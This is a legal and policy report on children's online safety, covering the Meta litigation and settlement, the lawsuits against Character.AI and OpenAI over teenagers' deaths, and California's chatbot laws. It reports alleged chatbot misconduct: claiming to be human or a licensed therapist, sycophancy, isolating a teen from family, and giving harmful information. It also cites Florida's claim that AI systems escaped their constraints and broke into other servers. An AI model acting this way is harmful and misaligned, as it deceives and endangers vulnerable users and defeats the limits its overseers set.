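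NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. In August 2024 the appeals court upheld the block on the assessments. The law's drafters had meant to regulate design, but they defined the danger partly by what children might see. A company therefore had to form an opinion about whether content was "harmful", and the state then required it to act on that opinion. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. It sent the other provisions back for closer study, and in March 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole law again.

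In June 2025 the Supreme Court made age-verification laws for websites with sexual material easier to defend. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas statute that required a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, whose dissent in *Brown* no other justice had joined, wrote for six justices. He reasoned that minors have no right to such material, so a state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The law therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important state interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a very similar federal law in 2004.

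*Paxton* helps states much less with social media, because most of what a 15-year-old sees on Instagram is speech that the state could not lawfully keep from her. Two months after that ruling, the Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

### Suing over the product

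Lawyers had meanwhile found a way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment. In 2017 three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed the phone's speed. The parents of two of them sued the app's maker, Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the manufacturer of a carelessly designed product, not trying to hold it responsible for anyone's message, and that their claim would have been the same if nobody had posted a picture taken with the filter.

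Thousands of families and school districts later sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over the design of their platforms. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, ruled on the alleged defects one by one. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms because these are ways of publishing other people's posts. It also barred claims that the companies should have limited session length by default or blocked use at certain hours. But the families could continue with claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks, filters that alter the face and the lack of optional tools for users to limit their own time.

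Deception claims are simpler because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A company can be held liable for telling parents its app is safe when its own research suggests otherwise. State attorneys general could bring these cases without new legislation because every state already had a consumer-protection law. When 29 states sued Meta in October 2023, they combined allegations of deceptive statements and unfair design with a claim under COPPA (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

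### The trials of 2026

The first big tests came in March. In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood claimed that their design had addicted her and damaged her mental health. A jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. The sum was trivial to them, but the case gave an early indication of how thousands of others might go.

In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. Investigators there had set up decoy profiles of children aged 14 and younger, and the state alleged that Meta steered these accounts towards explicit content and let adults contact them for sexual images. The campaign group ParentsTogether reports that the jury found Meta had misled consumers about safety and failed to protect young users from sexual material, solicitation and trafficking. A judge then heard the state's claim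 of public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people. The judge also ordered some design changes, which *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) compares with those Meta accepted elsewhere later that month.

The multistate case was much larger. In June, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide it without a trial because the two sides disputed facts that a jury would have to settle. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that she also ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met its notice and consent requirements. The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified about internal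 surveys of how often users met bullying, self-harm and violence. He said that Meta had kept the results private and published figures on breaches of its content rules, which created a false impression of safety.

Both sides had reasons to avoid a verdict. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, note that Meta had estimated its possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought very unlikely, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. The states faced a long trial and probably years of appeals on Section 230. The two sides settled on 26 August, less than ten days into the trial.

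### What Meta agreed to

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and Florida and New Mexico did not join. Meta denied wrongdoing but will pay the states about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.2 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which adds up the payment schedules, reports that $459 million of this resolves separate complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties.

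| Term | Guaranteed | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube are bound too |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Payments to states | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion |

Only a supervising parent can loosen the time limit. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards it. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

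The agreement sets numerical targets for age assurance, which few statutes do. Within a year, any commercial age-checking method Meta uses must mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. If Meta has not assessed new users' ages within 14 days, it will treat them as teenagers, whatever age they gave. Adults will therefore have to undergo the checks too, and privacy advocates expect Meta to collect more data on everyone.

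The settlement's default time limit and night-time block go further than the 2023 ruling, which barred the families' claims over the lack of either. Its terms on parental tools, age checks and filters correspond to claims that the ruling allowed to proceed. Jennifer King of Stanford University complained in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement does not change infinite scroll. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but the personalised one remains the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change their defaults and those who try a chronological feed tend to dislike it.

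The agreement's strangest terms depend on Meta's rivals. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants its competitors to bear the same costs. The stricter limits take effect only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent ones, whether by settlement, by law or voluntarily under audit. The states can collect the remaining $5 billion only if rivals with annual profits above $10 billion, a threshold that excludes Snap, also owe comparable sums.

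Each state therefore gains money if Meta's competitors accept Meta's terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the arrangement a bounty and has found no precedent for it. The 1998 tobacco settlement had a similar but milder provision, under which payments could shrink if cigarette makers outside the settlement gained market share and a state failed to make them pay into escrow. TikTok soon copied Meta's arrangement. Its September settlement with Alabama pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Calvert reports that some critics call the Meta deal "regulatory capture via litigation". Both capture theory and the tragedy narrative seem to apply here, though they are supposed to be rivals.

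Gonzalez Rogers signed the federal consent judgment on the day the parties filed it, after a hearing at which, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, she pressed the lawyers on its details. Her approval is little evidence that a legislature could have imposed the same terms. Under earlier cases quoted in Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the test is whether an agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and breaks no law or public policy. A company can agree to give up speech rights that the state could not have taken from it. For example, a 2024 California law required like counts to be hidden for minors, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court found that provision probably unconstitutional, although it let most of the law stand. Meta has now agreed to hide the counts in 47 states.

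Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jackson that users who lose access under the settlement may have no legal way to challenge it. A legislature would have had to debate the change publicly first, and the users could have sued over the resulting law.

### California tries a statute again

On 10 September, fifteen days after the settlement, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709. From January 2027 it forbids social media companies to offer Californians under 16 "addictive" features, which it defines as design choices such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. A company may keep a younger teenager's account if it removes these features, and must otherwise delete the account and the associated data, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).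 The law restricts the feed itself, which the settlement mostly left unchanged. A law Connecticut passed in 2026 also goes further than the settlement in places, requiring parental consent before a platform shows minors an addictive algorithmic feed.

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709 on 4 November, asking the courts to block the law before it takes effect. Meta argues in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). All three companies also invoke Section 230. The argument about editorial control has some force, because editors choose what to show people, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that platforms' moderation of their feeds can be protected expression. But the Court did not decide whether this applies to an algorithm that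 responds only to how users behave.

California can rely on a recent ruling. In August, a district judge rejected much the same claims and held that the addictive design of the companies' feeds was not protected speech, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the earlier case. Appeals courts will probably have to decide whether the judge was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had warned legislators that AB 1709 was so broad that it amounted to a ban on social media for younger teenagers. If judges agree, the state will find it harder to argue that the law concerns only design.

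### Whether the delay was necessary

COPPA is durable but narrow. The Design Code would have covered most of the internet that children use, but judges blocked it before it could protect anyone. The settlement falls somewhere between the two. It reaches teenagers in nearly every state but binds only one company, and its definition of a new competitor excludes apps whose main function is an AI chatbot, which a teenager could still use after reaching the two-hour limit.

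It should hold up better in court than a statute, since Meta consented to it and judges can enforce it. But most of the obligations last ten years, and PPC Land reads the text as ending the basic time limits and night-time block after five unless the rivals join. An independent auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general. The public will see summaries, but one researcher whom Bansal and Hendrix interviewed expects the full reports to stay confidential, which would make it hard for outsiders to learn whether the changes work. Nobody can measure their effect yet, because Meta's first deadlines fall in late December 2026 and others run well into 2027.

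COPPA appears to have done little to keep young children off the platforms. The boyd survey suggests that many families evaded the age limit, and 15 years later the states were still suing Meta over the data of children under 13.

The companies' defenders can fairly say that legislators lacked proof of harm for most of this period. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media caused changes in adolescent health across the population. Average effects can hide serious harm to a minority, but findings like these would have made it hard for a state to defend a ban under *Brown*.

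Scientists were still disputing social media's average effect on teenagers when Meta began losing in court in 2026. A jury does not need to settle that question to decide whether a company was careless or dishonest, and plaintiffs had by then obtained thousands of internal documents and could question the people who wrote them. Much of this evidence had existed for years, but it stayed inside the companies partly because courts had read Section 230 to end most suits before discovery, and Congress left that reading in place. The delay was therefore mostly a failure of lawmaking, which also contributed to the shortage of evidence. In December 2021, three months after the Haugen leak, a group of senators proposed a law to give independent researchers access to platforms' data, but it also stalled.

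## The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths against Character.AI and OpenAI

Chatbot companies have had less protection from families' lawsuits than Section 230 long gave social media companies. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Seven months later a federal judge let almost all of her claims proceed. Since then, private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and nine states have also sued it. No court has yet found that a chatbot caused a teenager's death, and most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints that no jury has tested.

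### The three best-known cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Megan Garcia's account of her son's death, which it had to treat as true at that stage of the case. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the same character, and died by suicide.

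Garcia blamed the app's design. The characters stuttered in text, showed an ellipsis as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The company did not verify users' ages, and until the summer of 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had developed an earlier language model at Google. By her account, Google refused to release that model in 2021 because of its safety policies, later supplied the founders' new company with computing power, and rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

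Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to a news report that the Free Speech Center republished. In court it argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, that its app was a service, not a product, and that it had owed Sewell no legal duty. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado died in November 2023, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that she was 13 when she started using chatbots and died by suicide within a year. Her parents alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations and away from her family and friends. She repeatedly told one of them that she was thinking of suicide. Her parents said it replied with sympathy, but the app never directed her to a crisis service or alerted an adult.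 Their case therefore rested more on what the app failed to do than on anything a chatbot urged her to do. Character.AI would not discuss the case but said it had invested heavily in safety, and Google said it had no part in designing or running the app.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for negligence and wrongful death, alleging that he had discussed his plan at length with ChatGPT, as Asianet Newsable reported. He had started using the chatbot for schoolwork, but according to the complaint, it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him practical information it should have withheld. The Raines say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. They also say the company cut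 short its safety tests of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it before a rival's product.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Both accounts could be largely true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies in between. The defence based on the terms of use is weaker, because OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT and had no reliable way to identify them.

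### Design, carelessness and deception

The families' lawyers mostly challenge the product as a whole, as the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* did. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Negligence requires proof that the company owed the victim a duty and was careless. In a failure-to-warn claim, families argue that the company knew of a danger and did not tell users or parents, who would have acted differently if they had known. Like the states that sued Meta, some families also claim deception, for example over chatbots that claimed to be therapists.

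One alleged defect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), it arises because, after a model has learned to produce text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The committee cites a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human respondents did, and users trusted the more sycophantic systems more. The study concerned quarrels between people, not suicide, but it supports the plaintiffs' claim that agreeableness comes from choices a developer could make differently.

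Section 230 fits such cases poorly because it covers only information that another party provided, and it counts anyone who helped create the information as a provider of it. No other person writes a chatbot's replies, and the company built and trained the system that generates them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect material that an AI system generates.

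The contrast with older services is still sharp. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred a suit accusing Google of advertising its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent investment apps made by other companies. Chatbot companies can try to claim the same protection by arguing that their systems only rework users' prompts and other people's writing, and OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*. Character.AI has a somewhat stronger argument because its users create many of the characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

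### The ruling in *Garcia*

Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether Garcia's claims could proceed if all of Garcia's allegations were true. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway's 49-page order, signed on 20 May 2025, does not discuss Section 230.

Conway accepted the first part of that argument. People have a right to receive speech as well as to speak, and a company may sometimes defend its customers' rights. The precedents she cited included a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against her young male customers. Character.AI could therefore invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, if those words were speech.

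On that point the defendants compared the chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which *Brown* protects, and to people on social media. Conway replied that a resemblance to protected media was not enough, and that the defendants had to explain *how* a chatbot was similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text). She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media, which asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to such a model. Conway thought a chatbot's output looked closer to that situation than to an algorithm carrying out its owner's views.

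Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". News reports and campaigners often made this sound more final than it was. She did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection, and Character.AI could have raised the argument again later with more evidence about how its system worked.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the ruling a mistake. AEI had earlier endorsed the company's point that courts have regularly dismissed suits blaming films, games and music for a young person's suicide or violence. FIRE, a free-speech group, called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. The critics have a good argument about listeners. If a chatbot's answers were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, and users would lose access to criticism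 that the First Amendment ordinarily protects. But accepting that chatbots produce speech would not decide the families' cases, because a company can be liable for false advertising or for failing to check ages either way.

Conway drew this kind of distinction in ruling on whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they have rejected product claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent games. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver. Garcia complained about both content and design, and Conway allowed the product claims only "so far as" they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

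A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, and a sexual message is clearly content. The characters' human mannerisms, which Conway listed among the design complaints, are harder to classify. A programmer may have decided that the characters should hesitate, but the user sees the hesitation only as words on a screen, such as "Uhm". The families' strongest factual allegation, that teenagers came to believe in these characters, raises the same difficulty, and a later judge could reasonably treat it as a complaint about content.

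The negligence claim survived because Garcia had alleged that the company released an app whose risks it could foresee and control. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because she said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway let the deception claim proceed because the characters insisted they were human, but noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. Conway also allowed a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16.

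Google also remained a defendant, because a company that helps integrate a component into a defective product can share liability for it. Conway postponed deciding whether her court had jurisdiction over the two founders. She dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present during the conversations.

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the decision historic in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits, and more did follow, but he thought it might give plaintiffs false hope about how they would end.

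### A settlement without a precedent

No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, because federal defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one ended before trial. On 7 January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI, its founders and Google told the court they had agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The Colorado cases included the Peralta family's. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described an agreement in principle. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reported that the judge dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case.

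The timing of the settlement was probably deliberate. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, points out that the social media companies were then weeks from a jury trial, and that the chatbot companies chose to settle instead. The families got an end to the litigation, and presumably money, without hearing lawyers argue in public about their children's mental health. Character.AI and Google avoided a verdict, an appeal and the publication of internal documents at a trial.

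Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Her court never decided whether Character.AI's output was speech, whether the app was defective, whether it had caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared the blame. A legislator drafting a chatbot law in 2026 therefore knew no more than in 2024 about how much the First Amendment would allow. Settlements compensate particular families, and parents have no obligation to continue a case for the benefit of other people's children. But when the clearest cases settle, courts develop the law from less clear ones.

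### The private suits against OpenAI

*Raine* has not reached a verdict, and more suits against OpenAI have followed. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two groups filed seven more on 6 November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Four of the seven cases involved deaths, but only one of those who died was under 18.

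California's courts have grouped many of the cases in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so one judge can manage their early stages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four more individual suits there in a single day in October 2026, as well as a proposed class action in federal court over the collection of children's data.

One of the four is about Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him a good life was impossible. The family's lawyers have a reason to stress his good health, since it would deprive OpenAI of the defence it used in *Raine*,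 that the boy was at risk long before he started using ChatGPT. Mathias's apparent good health does not prove that the chatbot caused his death. Teenagers sometimes hide distress from everyone around them, and the only published account of the conversations comes from the family's side.

Other plaintiffs are suing over violence against third parties. The Guardian (2026) reported 30 new suits in September from victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. They allege that ChatGPT induced the attack. In a Florida case, a widow says the chatbot helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised the First Amendment,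 as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. A court may therefore answer the First Amendment question that Conway left open in a case that doesn't involve companionship or a teenager's suicide.

### The states join in

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had been investigating the Florida State shooting and had widened the inquiry to possible criminal charges. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that he also added a killing linked to another Florida university after learning that the accused had used ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given only publicly available factual information and had not encouraged any crime. The case went to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge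 sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) adds that the request cites incidents in which the company's AI systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' servers.

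Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

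The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by calling ChatGPT safe and reliable when the company knew that the chatbot could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage suicide or violence. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the statements and gestures that the states call a façade, including the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and an unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research. The states also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Both sets of claims closely follow the states' case against Meta, which had settled seven weeks earlier. The theory about manipulation also has a precedent outside court. The California committee describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general told AI developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs were "dark patterns", designs that undermine a user's ability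 to choose freely.

The states also go beyond child safety. Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Frontier-model laws address this kind of risk, which the attorneys general have added to a case about children.

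These demands make the suits unusually broad, but the legal basis for them looks weak. A consumer-protection law lets a judge stop a company from misleading its customers, but it offers little guidance on whether a research programme is safe, and a judge would have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned. The states are more likely to win penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They may have included the larger demands to give up in negotiations.

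OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It says it will keep adding safeguards and would prefer state policies that cover the whole industry.

### What the companies changed, and when

Both companies had altered their products long before any court required it. The changes fall close to lawsuits, hearings and bills.

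| Date | Outside pressure | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds a pop-up with a crisis line and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s and promises parental controls |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue on 26 August | OpenAI admits the same day that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a week later promises parental controls |
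| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages, hours before the hearing |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor has two chatbot bills on his desk | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 29 October 2025 | Senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
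| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI begins using age prediction in ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | Florida's suit and new California bills are pending | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

The sequence strongly suggests that pressure worked, but not which kind. Garcia was among the parents who testified that September, and she attached documents from her lawsuit to her written statement (Garcia, 2025), so the suit and the hearing were not really separate. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered both companies to answer questions. When Character.AI announced its ban on under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Some of the work must also have started before the event it appears to answer, because an age-prediction system takes time to build.

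Character.AI's ban is the most drastic of these changes, and it goes further than most of the laws legislators were then considering. It came a year after Garcia sued, when the company faced lawsuits, a federal inquiry and bills in several legislatures. A company that expects a rule can save itself trouble by acting first, as the game industry did with its 1994 ratings, and it can later reverse a voluntary change without permission. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for age prediction. Altman said in October 2025 that age prediction would let the company relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, including those on erotica.

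Nearly all these measures depend on the user's age, so they do little for the adults in the November 2025 suits, who complained of the same sycophancy in the same model. OpenAI did withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for users of every age in February 2026, but it said that few people still chose it.

### How far lawsuits can govern AI

The Meta trial showed how much discovery can reveal, but the chatbot cases have so far put less on the public record. Garcia and the Raines obtained their sons' conversations through the boys' devices or accounts, not through court-ordered disclosure. Only the companies can provide evidence of what their staff knew, including test results, warnings from employees, and the number of other users in similar danger. The *Garcia* settlement ended the first good chance of airing such documents at trial. Companies can also use discovery to seek information from families.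 The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. A company is entitled to investigate other possible causes of a death, but requests like that may deter some families from suing.

Damages give a company a reason to prevent injuries that a lawyer can trace to its product. One award would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, but dozens of suits and state penalties for each violation could add up. The cheapest way to reduce that risk is often to exclude the users most likely to sue, as Character.AI did. Damages offer much less protection against small harms to millions of people, such as poorer judgement or fewer friendships, because no single user could prove a large enough loss to justify a lawsuit. Courts also award damages only after an injury, and juries cannot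 create a system like the drug law of 1938, which made companies show that a product was safe before selling it.

A judge can order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, and the parties can agree to much more than a judge could impose, as Meta did. But an order in one of these cases binds only the company being sued, and a state judge's order may apply only within that state. The Florida court could bar OpenAI from serving minors there without affecting any of its rivals. The court could not set a common standard for age assurance, require every developer to report serious incidents, or pay inspectors to check compliance after the case closed. OpenAI's request for industry-wide rules serves its own interests, but the company is right that only legislation could provide them.

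## California's two chatbot laws

California passed industry-wide rules for companion chatbots twice in eleven months. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026, adds age checks, time limits, risk assessments and independent audits. The second law, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires far more of companies than the first, but it still covers only companion chatbots, and almost all of its new duties protect only children.

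### What SB 243 requires

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam died. The bill was nearing its final votes when the Raines sued OpenAI that August. The next day, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) sent his colleagues a letter citing the case as a reason to support the bill. The bill passed the Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

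The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so a company cannot avoid the law by calling its product an assistant. The statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) counts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as companion chatbots because they speak in the first person and can recall earlier chats. The law exempts bots that only handle customer service, business operations or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, sex or anything outside the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship.

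Some of SB 243's duties protect users of any age. A company must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Three more duties applied only if the company knew the user was a minor. It had to tell the user that the chatbot was AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

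From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, and the office will publish the data. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Early versions of the bill also required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after companies objected.

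The duties to minors had the same flaw as COPPA, because a company that accepted whatever birth date a user typed in might never "know" it was talking to a child. The law also did not specify how well the crisis protocol had to work. Juliana Peralta's parents say Character.AI never referred her to a crisis service, which SB 243 would have required. But the *Raine* case, in which OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help, suggests that referrals alone may not be enough.

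### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

The legislature had also sent Newsom AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sponsored by Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that the bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. AB 1064 would have required companies to show that their chatbots could not foreseeably do such things, whereas SB 243 set out what companies had to do when a conversation went wrong.

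Trade associations asked for a veto in September. CCIA (2025), writing for a coalition of them, acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but called its definitions vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable. One clause would have restricted chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics said this would have companies and regulators decide what was true.

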